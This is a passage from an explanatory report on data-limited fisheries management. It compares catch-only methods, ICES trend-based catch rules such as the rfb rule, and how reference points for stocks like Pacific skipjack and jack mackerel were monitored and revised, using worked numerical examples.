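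Berkson and colleagues restrict the method to stocks with a natural mortality rate (M) of about 0.2 or less. If M were 0.8, the windfall in the example would equal only one year of sustainable catch, and the formula's result would be close to the average catch.

The formula can also fail badly for a depleted stock. If boats had taken 1,500 tonnes a year for 12 years, about 1,470 tonnes of fish would remain. Even with the correct Δ of 0.85, the formula gives about 880 tonnes a year, although the stock now adds only about 500. The result is too high because it estimates what the stock could have yielded over the whole period, when it was mostly much larger. Newman and colleagues make the same objection to using DCAC for overfishing limits, which should fall when the stock does. New England's scientists declined to use it that way for red crab, while the Pacific council used it for seven groundfish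 stocks with patchy catch records.

When the whole catch history is available, Berkson and colleagues prefer a successor called depletion-based stock reduction analysis (DB-SRA), which runs a population model through the catches year by year instead of averaging them. For each set of assumed inputs, including the stock's present condition, it finds the unfished biomass that would have allowed those catches and left the stock in that condition. It discards any set under which the stock would have died out. The overfishing limit is then F<sub>MSY</sub> times current biomass.

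### Scoring a stock's exploitation

For stocks that suit neither method, Berkson and colleagues tried to make the expert judgement behind the catch multipliers more systematic. A panel scores the stock from 1 (suggesting light exploitation) to 3 (heavy) on up to nine attributes, leaving out any that it cannot judge:

- how heavily fished the assessed stocks in the same fishery are
- how much of the habitat boats can reach
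- whether behaviour such as schooling makes the fish easy to catch
- whether body shape does
- whether boats target the species or take it as bycatch
- its natural mortality compared with the fishery's main species
- how often it appears in catches
- its price, and how often fishers keep it
- the trend in catches, if fishing effort has been stable

The panel averages the scores. If the average is below 1.5, the stock counts as lightly exploited and the overfishing limit is twice the past catch. From 1.5 to 2.5, it is moderately exploited and the limit equals the past catch. Above 2.5, it is heavily exploited and the limit is half the past catch. Managers then set the permitted catch at 50% to 90% of that limit, depending on how productive the stock is and how much risk they accept.

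Unlike the 1998 factors, these multipliers were derived explicitly. Berkson and colleagues used a surplus production curve that peaks at 40% of unfished biomass. On that curve, any stock between 19% and 65% of unfished biomass gives at least 80% of MSY, so they treated this range as moderate exploitation. For stocks between 5% and 20%, they calculated how far fishing would have to fall to reach F<sub>MSY</sub>, and the average factor was 0.48. For stocks between 66% and 90%, they calculated how far the yield could rise to reach MSY, and the average factor was 1.98.

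The cut-offs create large jumps in the catch limit. Suppose a bycatch species has past catches of 1,000 tonnes and its nine scores add up to 14.5, an average of 1.61. Its limit is 1,000 tonnes. If the panel lowers two of the scores by one point each, the average drops to 1.39 and the limit doubles to 2,000 tonnes. Berkson and colleagues called a success rate above 70% acceptable for this kind of classification, so by their own standard nearly three stocks in ten could be in the wrong class. They also described a simpler option, which merges the light and moderate classes and uses a factor of 1.0 for both. This removes the most dangerous error, doubling the catch of a stock that can't withstand it, but it also holds back fisheries that could safely expand.

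Newman and colleagues' deeper objection is that most of the attributes never change. A fish's shape, behaviour and habitat stay the same while the stock collapses, so a second scoring ten years later could give much the same answer. Newman and colleagues recommend giving more weight to indicators that respond to fishing, such as trends in landings or catch rates.

### How the rules did in simulations

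The main comparison of these rules comes from a 2014 simulation study led by Tom Carruthers, who also co-wrote Newman and colleagues' account of it. His team simulated stocks of mackerel, butterfish, porgy, snapper, sole and rockfish, each starting below 50%, at 50–100% or at 100–150% of B<sub>MSY</sub>. They then managed the stocks with different rules and recorded the chance of overfishing and the long-term yield.

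Multiples of past catch did worse than every other method. Catch limits equal to the average, median or highest past catch led to a high chance of overfishing and low yields, and the results were even worse for stocks that started below B<sub>MSY</sub>. A limit of 75% of the average catch did fairly well for stocks above half of B<sub>MSY</sub> and badly for those below it.

The Schaefer curve can explain that dividing line. At half of B<sub>MSY</sub>, a stock's surplus is exactly 75% of the maximum, so if past catches averaged MSY, the 75% rule takes just what such a stock produces. A larger stock grows under the rule, while a smaller one shrinks a little faster each year. Any fixed catch has this problem, and a lower percentage only moves the dividing line down.

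Rules that used some information about current abundance performed best, such as setting F as a fraction of M and multiplying it by a survey estimate, or running DB-SRA with a reasonable estimate of the stock's condition. These rules worked well with imprecise estimates but not with biased ones. This is plausible because the errors partly cancel out when a survey is too high one year and too low the next, while a survey that is always too high leads to too much fishing every year. DB-SRA and DCAC were unsuitable for short-lived species, especially at low biomass.

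Some complex models did worse than the simple rules. A delay-difference model, which resembles a small assessment, sometimes did worse than a rule combining a fraction of M with a rough survey, because the model held the stock's productivity and the fleet's efficiency constant. For every method the team tested, setting the permitted catch 25% below the overfishing limit reduced yields only slightly but made overfishing much less likely.

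Participants at the workshop where Carruthers presented the results noted that the simulated managers kept recalculating the average from recent years, whereas real managers may keep the original period. This could affect the catch multiples in particular. The simulations also assumed that fleets caught exactly what they were allowed. Despite both points, past catches alone are probably still a worse guide than even a poor survey, but the size of the gap may differ in real fisheries.

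Berkson and colleagues describe a comparison of DB-SRA's overfishing limits with those from full assessments of 31 stocks. DB-SRA underestimated the limit for flatfish by a factor of 0.55 and for other stocks of low vulnerability by a factor of 0.83, and was largely unbiased for vulnerable stocks other than flatfish. The Pacific council corrected for these errors when it applied the method to 42 data-poor stocks. Assessed stocks are probably better documented than those 42, so the corrections may not fully apply to them.

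### What a catch record can't show

In NOAA's 2025 guidance, Methot and colleagues conclude that managers can use all of these catch-only methods to set catch limits and to judge whether overfishing is occurring, but not to judge whether a stock is overfished. The methods start from an assumption about the stock's condition, so their estimates of that condition mostly reflect the assumption.

CMSY, a widely used catch-only method, shows how this happens. *Species traits determined different responses to “zero-growth” policy in China’s marine fisheries* lists its inputs as catches, a range for the growth rate r, and ranges for biomass as a share of unfished biomass in the first and last years. Its outputs include biomass relative to B<sub>MSY</sub>, which on the Schaefer curve is twice the share of unfished biomass. An analyst who assumes that the stock ended between 20% and 60% of its unfished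 size has therefore already assumed that it ended between 40% and 120% of B<sub>MSY</sub>. The catch record can only narrow that range by ruling out combinations that would have wiped out the stock.

Catches give useful information about a stock's scale, because the stock must have been large and productive enough to supply them. The stock in the earlier example yielded 1,500 tonnes a year for 12 years and fell to about 1,470 tonnes. Suppose an analyst knows its growth rate but wrongly assumes that it is at 40% of its unfished size, the value that US applications of DB-SRA had used up to 2014.

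| | Analyst's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Unfished biomass (tonnes) | 11,500 | 10,000 |
| Maximum sustainable yield (tonnes) | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| Current biomass (tonnes) | 4,600 | 1,470 |
| Overfishing limit (tonnes) | 920 | 290 |

The estimate of MSY is only 15% too high, but the overfishing limit is more than three times too high. A catch of 600 tonnes would be judged safe, although it takes about 40% of the remaining fish. This also casts doubt on the other half of NOAA's conclusion, because a judgement about overfishing based on a catch-only limit is only as reliable as the assumed condition of the stock. The judgement is safer where evidence from outside the catch record, such as a sample of fish lengths, supports that assumption. Berkson and colleagues point out that scientists and managers can't tell whether a catch-only limit is too strict or too generous unless they monitor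 some indicator of the fishery and respond to it.

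## Rules that adjust the catch to a trend

If scientists repeat a survey every year, they can see whether a stock grew or shrank under the last catch limit, and managers can raise or lower the next limit to match. They can do this without knowing how many fish there are or where the surplus curve peaks.

ICES advises this way on its category 3 stocks, which have a reliable survey trend but no trusted assessment. About 48 of the 175 fish stocks it advised on in 2020 were in category 3, according to figures in *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management* (Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2022).

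### Two years over three

The first rule dates from ICES's 2012 framework for data-limited stocks and remained the standard method until 2021:

new advice = last advice × (average of the last two survey values ÷ average of the three before them)

The survey in the western English Channel caught 1.33, 1.13, 0.84, 0.60 and 1.03 kilograms of plaice an hour in the years from 2017 to 2021. The last two values average 0.81 and the first three 1.10, so the ratio is 0.74 and the rule would cut the advised catch by 26%.

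Surveys are noisy, however. If each value has an error (σ) of 0.2, the ratio typically strays about 18% from 1 even when the stock hasn't changed. ICES therefore limited each change in its advice to 20% in either direction. This cap also slowed the response to real declines. If a stock halves and the catch falls by only 20%, the share of the stock that boats take rises by 60%.

The cap seems to have set the plaice advice in several years. The advice rose by 20% for 2018, and fell by 20% for 2021 and again for 2022, according to the yearly figures in *cat3advice* (Fischer, 2025), a manual for software that applies ICES's rules. The cuts may not have reduced fishing much, because boats had been catching less than ICES advised. In 2019 they caught 2,091 tonnes against advice of 3,648, and their 2021 catch was still below the 1,742 tonnes advised for 2022.

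ICES added a precautionary cut of 20% for stocks in poor condition, meaning that fishing mortality was above F<sub>MSY</sub> or spawning biomass was below half of B<sub>MSY</sub>. After making the cut, it could not consider another for three years. ICES often judged a stock's condition with a surplus production model, which it had tested on 12 simulated stocks. *Using a genetic algorithm to optimize a data-limited catch rule* (Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) pooled the test results and found that the model recognised 99% of cases in good condition but only 42% of those in poor condition. At that rate, any one check would have missed more than half of the stocks that needed the cut.

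### Holding a stock where it is

The main objection to the 2012 rule is that it has no target. It keeps a stock roughly where it was at the start, as Fischer and colleagues argued when they recommended phasing out the rule.

Suppose fishing has reduced the imaginary stock from the first section to 10,000 tonnes, a tenth of its unfished size. Its surplus is 3,600 tonnes a year. If boats take exactly that, the survey stays flat, the ratio is 1, and the rule keeps advising 3,600 tonnes, although the stock could produce nearly three times as much.

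The precautionary cut lowers the advice to 2,880 tonnes and, if the diagnosis is right, the stock starts to grow. If later advice rose in proportion to the survey, boats would keep taking 28.8% of the stock, which would settle at 28,000 tonnes, well below the 50,000 that produce the maximum yield. It would probably settle even lower, because the two survey averages are two and a half years apart but ICES applied the rule every two years, so the advice would grow faster than the stock.

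In the doctoral thesis *Developing empirical management procedures to meet management objectives for data-limited fisheries*, Fischer (2022) concluded that ICES's practice at the time did not ensure the sustainable and precautionary fishing that international treaties require.

### The rfb rule

The replacement keeps the trend and adds three terms:

new advice = last advice × r × f × b × m

- **r** is the two-over-three ratio from the 2012 rule.
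- **f** is the average length of the fish caught, divided by a reference length. It falls below 1 under heavy fishing.
- **b** is the latest survey value divided by a trigger value, and never more than 1. It cuts the advice when the survey index is low.
- **m** is a fixed precautionary multiplier, which depends on how fast the species grows.

If the last advice was 1,000 tonnes, the trend (r = 0.85) lowers it to 850 tonnes, the length term (f = 0.94) lowers it to 799, b = 1 leaves it unchanged, and the multiplier (m = 0.95) lowers it to 759.

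The rule appeared in ICES's technical guidelines in 2022 and is also in the 2025 edition, which Fischer's manual follows. The advice lasts two years and may rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 30%, but these caps apply only while b is 1. If the latest survey value in the example were 70% of the trigger, b would be 0.7 and the advice would be 531 tonnes, a 47% cut. The 30% cap would not apply, whereas the 2012 cap would have kept the advice at 800 tonnes or more.

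For the plaice, r was 0.74, f 0.93, b 1 and m 0.95, which gives 1,134 tonnes. That 35% cut from 1,742 tonnes exceeds the cap, so ICES advised 1,219 tonnes for each of 2023 and 2024. The largest permitted rise is smaller than the largest permitted fall, so the catch needs two of those rises, or four years, to return to 1,742 tonnes.

ICES has two other rules of the same family:

| Rule | When it applies | New advice | Multiplier (m) | Advice lasts |
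|---|---|---|---|---|
| rfb | Survey and catch lengths, slow to medium growth | Last advice × r × f × b × m | 0.95 or 0.90 | Two years |
| rb | No reliable catch lengths; a last resort | Last advice × r × b × m | 0.5 | Two years |
| Constant harvest rate (chr) | Faster-growing species | Survey value × target harvest rate × b × m | 0.5 | One year |

All three rules have the same caps. The rb rule has no target, so its multiplier keeps reducing the catch. If the survey stays flat and b is 1, the advice falls by the maximum 30% every two years, from 1,000 tonnes to 343 in three steps. The survey ratio would have to reach 2 to keep the advice steady.

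### The reference points inside the rule

The rfb rule doesn't need an estimate of MSY, but it still contains provisional reference points, and the reference length is the most important of them. It is the average length scientists would expect if fishing mortality equalled natural mortality, which is the old rule of thumb for F<sub>MSY</sub>. Let Lc be the length at which boats start to catch the fish, L∞ the length that old fish approach, and k the speed at which they approach it. A fish with a k of 0.2 covers about 18% of its remaining growth each year. The average length of the fish caught is then

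average length = (Z × Lc + k × L∞) / (Z + k)

where Z is the total death rate. If F = M, Z is 2M. The rule also assumes that M is 1.5 times k, so Z is 3k, and the equation reduces to

reference length = 0.75 × Lc + 0.25 × L∞

For the plaice, Lc is 264 millimetres and L∞ is 585, so the reference length is 344 millimetres. Neither assumption behind that length comes from data on the plaice. If M were equal to k, the reference length would be 371 millimetres, and if M were twice k, it would be 328. The average plaice in the 2021 catch measured 319 millimetres, so f could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.97.

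Average length also responds weakly to fishing. By the same equation, an average length of 319 millimetres implies a fishing mortality of roughly twice M, yet f cuts the advised catch by only 7%. The cut recurs every two years as long as the fish stay short, so the rule corrects heavy fishing slowly.

For the same reason, the multiplier is more cautious than 0.95 suggests. Fischer points out that it has the same effect as raising the reference length, in this case from 344 to 362 millimetres, so it doesn't keep shrinking the catch. Fish that long imply a fishing rate of about half of M. If F<sub>MSY</sub> equals M, that rate yields about three-quarters of the maximum on the Schaefer curve.

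The trigger in b is provisional too. By default it is 1.4 times the lowest survey value on record. ICES uses the same 1.4 buffer for well-studied stocks.

Scientists set the reference length and the trigger in the first year and keep them fixed, so the trigger can't fall as the stock declines. But ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) considers MSY reference points valid for only about five to ten years and calls for regular reviews. The manual gives no such period for the values in the rfb rule. It allows different assumptions about M, but simulations of the particular stock should support any change from the default settings.

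### How far the safeguard helps a depleted stock

If the imaginary stock stuck at 10,000 tonnes is at the lowest level the survey has recorded, the trigger corresponds to 14,000 tonnes and b is 0.71. If f and m are both 0.95, the advice drops from 3,600 tonnes to about 2,320, and the caps don't limit the cut. If the survey is still flat two years later, the advice drops again, so the rule can't settle into the same steady catch as its predecessor.

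However, b returns to 1 once the stock passes 14,000 tonnes, which is only 14% of its unfished size and below the 20% that many managers use as a limit. Further recovery depends on the length term and the multiplier, and therefore on the assumptions behind the reference length. The safeguard works better if the survey began before the stock was depleted, but then the lowest value on record is recent, and b won't have fallen below 1 until the stock was close to that value.

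The default trigger can also be too strict. If all survey estimates of a lightly fished stock are between 80% and 100% of its unfished size, 1.4 times the lowest value is 112%, so the stock would always be below its trigger. b would then cut the advised catch every two years unless the fish were long enough for f to offset the cut.

### Tests on 29 simulated stocks

Fischer, De Oliveira and Kell (2020), in *Linking the performance of a data-limited empirical catch rule to life-history traits*, tested the basic rule, without the multiplier, on 29 simulated stocks that the later studies also used. Their k values range from 0.08 for blackbellied anglerfish, through 0.19 for pollack and 0.38 for whiting, to 1.0 for sandeel.

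Each simulation began with 100 years of fishing. In one version, fishing was light for 75 years, then the fishing rate climbed over 25 years to 80% of the level that would wipe the stock out. In another, the fishing rate followed a random path. The rule then set catches for 50 years, and the team repeated each run 500 times with random variation in recruitment and errors in the survey and length data. They measured risk as the share of years in which spawning biomass was below a limit, the biomass at which recruitment is 30% below its unfished level. They assumed a steepness of 0.75, which puts the limit at about 16% of unfished biomass.

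The rule's performance depended most on a stock's growth rate, k. The rule kept stocks with a k of up to about 0.32 at or above B<sub>MSY</sub>, but it did very badly for faster-growing species and raised their risk of collapse. Fischer and colleagues concluded that it should not be used for stocks with a k of 0.32 or more.

The timing of the data explains much of this. Scientists meeting in 2022 had plaice surveys up to 2021 and advised on catches for 2023 and 2024, so the newest survey was three years old by the end of that period. Many of the plaice counted in that survey would still be alive, but a stock of a short-lived species might consist entirely of fish born since.

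The comparison with the 2012 rule was less one-sided. Fischer and colleagues scored each rule by how far biomass and catch were from their MSY values, how much the catch varied, and the risk. The 2012 rule scored better than the untuned rfb rule for most stocks, but its results depended heavily on the state of the stock when it was first applied. After the long increase in fishing, it generally left a high risk, while the rfb rule gave similar results from either starting point. For pollack, the rfb rule was too cautious, since biomass was still about 1.5 times B<sub>MSY</sub> after 50 years. On the Schaefer curve, this loses a quarter of the maximum yield.

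The team then used a computer search to tune the rule. Tuning a separate version for each group of species improved the score by 68% for slow growers and 67% for medium ones, but only 28% for fast ones. For pollack, advice every two years scored best. Yearly advice made the score 20% worse, partly because more frequent changes make catches less stable, and advice every three years made it 12% worse.

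For the slow growers, the search gave the length term no weight and the safeguard very little, which moved the rule back towards a pure trend rule. Risk was only one of four items in the score, so a better yield could offset slightly more risk. *Application of explicit precautionary principles in data-limited fisheries management* built a risk limit into the search, which makes it more relevant to ICES, whose own standard is a risk of at most 5%. Its results were sensitive to how much error was assumed in the data. The study also led to the conditional caps, because caps that always apply can stop a depleted stock from recovering. In 2020 an ICES workshop reported that multipliers matched to a species' life history reduced the risk, and the current values of m follow that approach.

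The evidence for the rfb rule comes mostly from one team working with one set of simulated stocks, though the thesis confirmed the tuned settings on several real stocks that have more data. The version tested in 2021 multiplied the last observed catch, but ICES multiplies its last advised catch, which can matter when boats don't catch what ICES advises. The 2025 guidelines allow scientists to use an average of recent catches instead if catches and advice differ greatly. For the plaice, this would have raised the starting point from 1,742 to 1,865 tonnes.

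### A constant harvest rate for faster-growing fish

For species with a k between 0.32 and 0.45, ICES's 2022 guidance suggested a rule based on a harvest rate instead. This rate is the catch divided by the survey value, so it needs no estimate of biomass in tonnes. Scientists choose a target rate and multiply it by the latest survey value, the safeguard b and a multiplier of 0.5. The previous advice therefore affects the new advice only through the caps.

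The 2012 framework already had a version of this, which ICES applied to greater silver smelt off East Greenland and Iceland from 2012 to 2019. Experts picked a period when the stock seemed stable or growing and used the average harvest rate from that period. The newer method averages the harvest rates from years when the fish caught were, on average, longer than the reference length.

This method fails on the plaice data. The average length never exceeded 340 millimetres from 2014 to 2021, so no year passes the 344-millimetre test and no target can be set. Fischer lowers the reference to 330 millimetres purely to demonstrate the calculation. Two years then meet the test, which gives a target of 2,212 tonnes of catch per kilogram an hour in the survey. With a survey value of 1.03 and the multiplier of 0.5, the advice is 1,138 tonnes before the cap. A 2024 review moved the real stock from the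 rfb rule to a harvest-rate rule, with a target set by simulation.

When Fischer and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on the same 29 stocks, it almost always scored better than the equivalent rfb rule, even for slow-growing species. The risk is in choosing the target. Whiting gave at least 90% of MSY at any harvest rate between 0.2 and 0.6, but anglerfish did so only in a narrow range below 0.15, so a moderate error in its target could lead to overfishing. If a stock was overfished in every year with data, none of those years provides a safe target.

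With default settings and no multiplier, the harvest-rate rule also left depleted pollack depleted. The stock's average biomass over the following 50 years closely tracked its starting biomass. Pollack's risk rose above 5% after the random fishing histories, and no adjustment without the multiplier lowered it enough. A multiplier of 0.5 seemed safe for every stock with a k below 0.45, though it reduced yield somewhat for the slow growers. The multiplier can't correct for a change of survey vessel or gear, because the target rate is valid only for the survey that produced it.

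Neither rule suits the fastest-growing fish. Even with a perfect survey, no constant harvest rate yielded 30% of MSY from sandeel. For such species, Fischer and colleagues suggest looking at escapement strategies, in which managers decide how many fish must survive to spawn and let boats catch the rest.

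## Monitoring and revision

In its trend rules, ICES fixes the reference length and the trigger in the first year. Managers who borrow a spawning ratio or a catch multiple also tend to keep it unchanged once it is in force. Under paragraph 6 of Annex II, enhanced monitoring is meant to let States replace such values. Where the history can be traced, fisheries bodies have revised many of them, but slowly, and only sometimes because they had better data on the fish.

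### Monitoring that could change a reference point

The Fish Stocks Agreement doesn't define enhanced monitoring, but paragraph 6 of Annex II and article 6(5) both link it to revision. A reasonable test of such monitoring is therefore whether the extra data could show that a reference point or management measure is wrong.

Annex I of the United Nations text names the main sources of such data.

| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
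|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | Catch and effort for each tow, longline set or day of fishing | Whatever crews leave out |
| Observers on board | Discards, bycatch and a check on the logbooks | Trips without an observer |
| Port sampling | Lengths and ages of landed fish | Fish that never reach port |
| Surveys | A trend that doesn't depend on where boats choose to fish | The number of fish, unless scientists know what share the gear catches |

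Only logbooks are required unconditionally. Surveys are required "where appropriate", and observers and port sampling are examples of how States "should" verify their data. Under Annex I, States should also record each vessel's length, tonnage, engine power and gear, so that scientists can adjust catch rates for improvements in the boats. If boats become 3% more efficient every year, an unchanged catch per day after ten years would mean the stock had shrunk by about a quarter.

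Good records of a light fishery can correct some borrowed values. When few fish die from fishing, the death rate estimated from age samples is almost entirely natural mortality (M). If the samples lower the estimate of M from 0.2 to 0.15, the fishing rate that leaves a spawning potential ratio of 40% falls from 0.30 to 0.225 for the simple example fish used earlier.

These records say much less about how much fishing the stock could stand. Take two stocks that both have an unfished biomass of 100,000 tonnes. One has a growth rate (r) of 0.4 and a maximum sustainable yield of 10,000 tonnes, and the other has half of each. On the Schaefer curve, ten years of steady catches would leave these shares of the unfished biomass:

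| Yearly catch (tonnes) | Stock with an MSY of 10,000 | Stock with an MSY of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 6,000 | 82% | 68% |

At a catch of 2,000 tonnes, a survey with a typical error of 20% would hardly distinguish the two stocks, although one can support twice the catch of the other. A catch of 6,000 tonnes would make the difference much easier to see, but it would eventually wipe out the weaker stock.

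Methot and colleagues list a lack of contrast in the data among the reasons US scientists fall back on proxies. A cautious provisional limit can therefore last, even with good records, because it restricts the variation in fishing that would provide this contrast. Managers could raise the catch in steps and agree beforehand which survey result would make them reverse the increase. If fish move slowly between grounds, managers could also allow heavier fishing on one ground than another and compare the two.

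### What was revised, and when

| Reference points or rules | Set | Revised | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US technical guidance on reference points | 1998 | 2025 | Mixed |
| ICES rules for stocks with landings data or less | 2012 | Not by 2022 | None |
| Pacific skipjack tuna, interim target | 2015 | 2022 | From a fixed 50% to a formula that gave about 50% |
| South Pacific jack mackerel | 2014 | Reviewed in 2022 | Stricter at low biomass |

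Some US reference points did change in the 27 years between the two editions of the US guidance. The Pacific council raised its spawning ratio for rockfish in 2000, after several stocks had collapsed. But most spawning ratios in US plans are more than 20 years old. An old value may still be right, and Methot and colleagues conclude that later research modified the 1998 advice without overturning it. Even so, they want each plan's proxies tested again in simulations.

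Revisions are delayed partly because changing a number in a council's fishery management plan can take a formal amendment. US guidelines now suggest that councils consider a process for updating criteria quickly. A 2024 paper from the US fisheries agency explained how to word a plan so that it specifies the method instead of the number, which lets scientists update the number in each assessment.

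In the North Atlantic, the best evidence of success would be stocks moving out of the data-limited categories. ICES (2016) reported that more than 60% of the 260 stocks it advised on lacked the data and knowledge for a full assessment, and its 2022 guidance gave the same share. Both figures are rounded, and stocks move into these categories as well as out of them, but six years of work seem to have produced little net movement.

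ICES was slowest to revise its rules for the stocks with the least data. In 2021 it began to replace its 2012 rules for stocks with a survey or a model that shows trends, but in 2022 it was still using the 2012 approach for categories 4 to 6, which have little more than catch or landings records. Without a survey, scientists have few ways to find out whether a rule is working, so there is less evidence to prompt a revision.

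### Pacific skipjack

In 2015 WCPFC set an interim target for skipjack of keeping spawning biomass at 50% of what it would be without fishing, and required a review of the target by 2019. Skipjack already had a full assessment, so the target was provisional by choice and not for lack of data.

Pacific island countries and their partners in the Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) later restated the reasons for the target in FFA Members' *Draft Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for WCPO Skipjack* (2022). The target was well above the 20% limit and would keep fishing effort and catch rates roughly where they were. It would also let spawning biomass rise slightly from its 2012 level and would yield about 90% of MSY.

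Later assessments changed the estimate of the stock's condition in 2012. *Further Updates to WCPO Skipjack Tuna Projected Stock Status* (2021), by the Pacific Community, the commission's scientific adviser, reports that the 2014 assessment put it at 51% of the unfished level, the 2016 assessment at 48% and the 2019 assessment at 42%. The 2019 model used new information on the size at which skipjack mature, divided the ocean into different regions and changed some settings. Projections from the next assessment, in 2022, imply that the figure for 2012 was about 60%.

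Each new estimate changed how much fishing by purse seiners, the boats that encircle schools of tuna with a net, would meet the same target. The table shows the effort that would bring the stock to each level in the long run, compared with effort in 2012.

| Target (share of unfished biomass) | 2019 assessment | 2022 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% less | No change |
| 46% | 15% less | 20% more |
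| 42% | No change | 40% more |
| 40% | 5% more | 52% more |

If the commission had enforced the 50% target after the 2019 assessment, it would have cut purse-seine effort by a quarter, and by 2022 the cut would have looked unnecessary. If it had lowered the target to 42% to keep effort unchanged, the new target would have allowed 40% more effort by 2022. A target revised promptly on the best information available would therefore have needed another revision within three years. The estimated risk of the stock falling below the limit was 2% or less in all of these cases, though the Pacific Community warned that its models probably understated the uncertainty.

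The review took about three years. Members first asked for analysis of targets from 44% to 50%, then of targets from 36% to 40%, and then for fishing mortality at each level. In late 2022 the commission replaced the fixed percentage with a formula, which remains in WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for WCPO Skipjack Tuna* (2025). The target is now the average of two values:

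- the stock's average level from 2018 to 2021
- the level it would reach in the long run under agreed baseline fishing, including purse-seine effort at its 2012 level

The average was 50.5% in the 2022 assessment. If a new assessment changes scientists' view of the stock, both values can change without anyone renegotiating a number. A real decline after 2021 doesn't lower the first value because the formula always uses the years 2018 to 2021, whereas a formula based on the latest four years would give a lower value.

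The formula assumes recent fishing was about right. If it was too heavy, the target would be too low, and comparing the stock with its target would not reveal the mistake. The harvest control rule gives some protection because its thresholds are fixed. It leaves fishing at the baseline while the stock is between 40% and 57% of its unfished level, and reduces fishing if the stock drops below 40%. Catch or effort can change by at most 10% from one management period to the next, so the response to a sudden fall in the stock would be slow.

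The procedure is still called interim and can remain in force until February 2031, more than 15 years after the first interim target. Its monitoring plan gives high priority to the data needed to run the rule, such as catches, fish sizes and tag recaptures, and low priority to extra data on growth, maturity, population structure and movement. The low priority is understandable because the rule can run without the extra data, but new information on maturity and population structure led to much of the change in 2019.

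### Jack mackerel, and limits without recorded reasons

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) has used reference points for jack mackerel since 2014. According to SPRFMO's *Jack Mackerel Harvest Control Rule (Adjusted Annex K)*, a workshop reviewed them in 2022, introduced a limit on spawning biomass and proposed a stricter rule that would close the directed fishery whenever the stock was expected to fall below that limit. The published explanation doesn't identify the evidence that prompted the change.

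The limit is the lowest recorded ratio of actual to unfished spawning biomass, multiplied by the latest estimate of unfished biomass. If several years of poor recruitment reduce that estimate, the limit in tonnes falls too. If scientists also recalculate the lowest ratio in every assessment, the limit will also fall when the stock sinks to a new low. The same happens when managers keep updating a limit set at the lowest survey value.

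Revision is harder when nobody recorded why a value was chosen. Taylor, Miller and Duprey (2024), in *A Review of Objectives, Reference Points, and Performance Indicators*, compared the five regional tuna commissions and found that they defined their limits differently. The origin of some limits was unclear, and the choices seemed to reflect each commission's history, culture and policy. They found a scientific description of the choice only at the commission for the eastern Pacific.

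This criticism seems a little harsh on WCPFC, which had commissioned a study of candidate limits from Preece and colleagues before it chose 20%. But the general problem is serious, because managers who don't know what a limit is for can't tell whether new information is a reason to move it. A limit meant to protect recruitment should change when scientists learn more about recruitment, while one meant to mark a point of no return should change only with evidence about recovery.

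The skipjack target shows why it is useful to record the reasons for a target. Under the 2022 assessment, two of those reasons no longer held, because the 50% level gave only 75% of MSY and put the stock 17% below its 2012 level instead of slightly above it. Members could see this, and also that the target still kept purse-seine effort at its 2012 level with an estimated 0% risk of breaching the limit.

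### Lowering a standard to fit a decline

Revising a biomass reference point is most dangerous after the stock has shrunk. Methot and colleagues describe three possible causes of a fall in recruitment. Fishing may have left too few spawners, which managers can reverse by fishing less. Conditions in the sea may be poor for a few years, or they may have changed for long enough to justify new reference points.

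Wrongly blaming a stock's decline on a less productive ocean can lead managers to raise the catch, as the imaginary stock from the first section shows. Its harvest control rule allows a fishing mortality (F) of 0.15 when biomass is at least 40,000 tonnes, and reduces F linearly to zero at 20,000 tonnes. Suppose biomass has fallen to 30,000 tonnes, so the rule permits a catch of 2,250 tonnes. Scientists then wrongly conclude that the ocean has become less productive and that the unfished biomass is now 60,000 tonnes instead of 100,000. Managers lower both biomass reference points by 40%, to 24,000 and 12,000 tonnes, which doubles the permitted catch to 4,500 tonnes.

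The table shows where the stock would settle under each set of points. In the first row, the ocean hasn't changed and the stock's growth rate was always 0.2 instead of the 0.4 that managers assumed, so F = 0.15 was too high from the start.

| Real cause of the decline | Points kept | Points lowered by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing | 36,800 tonnes, yearly catch of 4,650 | 25,000 tonnes, yearly catch of 3,750 |
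| A less productive ocean | 38,800 tonnes, yearly catch of 5,480 | 37,500 tonnes, yearly catch of 5,630 |

If overfishing was the cause, lowering the reference points leaves the stock about a third smaller and the catch about a fifth lower. Managers would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because at 25,000 tonnes the stock would be above the new threshold and look healthy. If the ocean was the cause, keeping the old reference points reduces the catch by less than 3%.

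Methot and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in the language of hypothesis tests. They call it a Type I error to see an environmental change that hasn't happened, and a Type II error to miss a real one. The Type I error generally worries them more, especially when it lowers the target for a stock that fishing has depleted. Like Restrepo and colleagues in 1998, they would presume that fishing caused a decline and put the burden of proof on anyone who blames the environment. Recent workshops have asked for four things before accepting such a claim:

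- consistent evidence that the environment changed
- a similar change in several stocks
- a stock size that hardly responded to changes in fishing, unless scientists can account for a link between fishing and the environment
- good reason to expect that conditions won't return to normal before the next major assessment

Scientists have accepted such a claim for tanner crab in the Bering Sea. They average its recruitment only from 1982 onwards, because the regional climate shifted in 1976–77 and young crabs take five to six years to show up in the recruitment figures. Averaging only the most recent years would be simpler but is risky for recruitment, because every run of bad years would be treated as normal. Methot and colleagues recommend a recent average, over about five years or one generation of fish, for growth and for the characteristics of the fishery.

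Missing a real change can also restrict catches needlessly. Suppose the law requires managers to rebuild the imaginary stock to its old B<sub>MSY</sub> of 50,000 tonnes, but the ocean now supports only 60,000 tonnes without fishing. The catch would have to stay at about 3,330 tonnes, some 40% less than the stock could safely provide. Raising the reference points after a few good years can do the same by forcing a rebuilding plan on a stock that doesn't need one.

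Methot and colleagues outline a compromise that they believe nobody has tried in practice. Managers would set the rebuilding target from current conditions but keep the long-term B<sub>MSY</sub> in the harvest control rule, so that fishing falls whenever the stock does, whatever the cause. They want the approach tested in simulations first. In the example, the rebuilding target would drop to 30,000 tonnes, while the rule would still start cutting F at 40,000.

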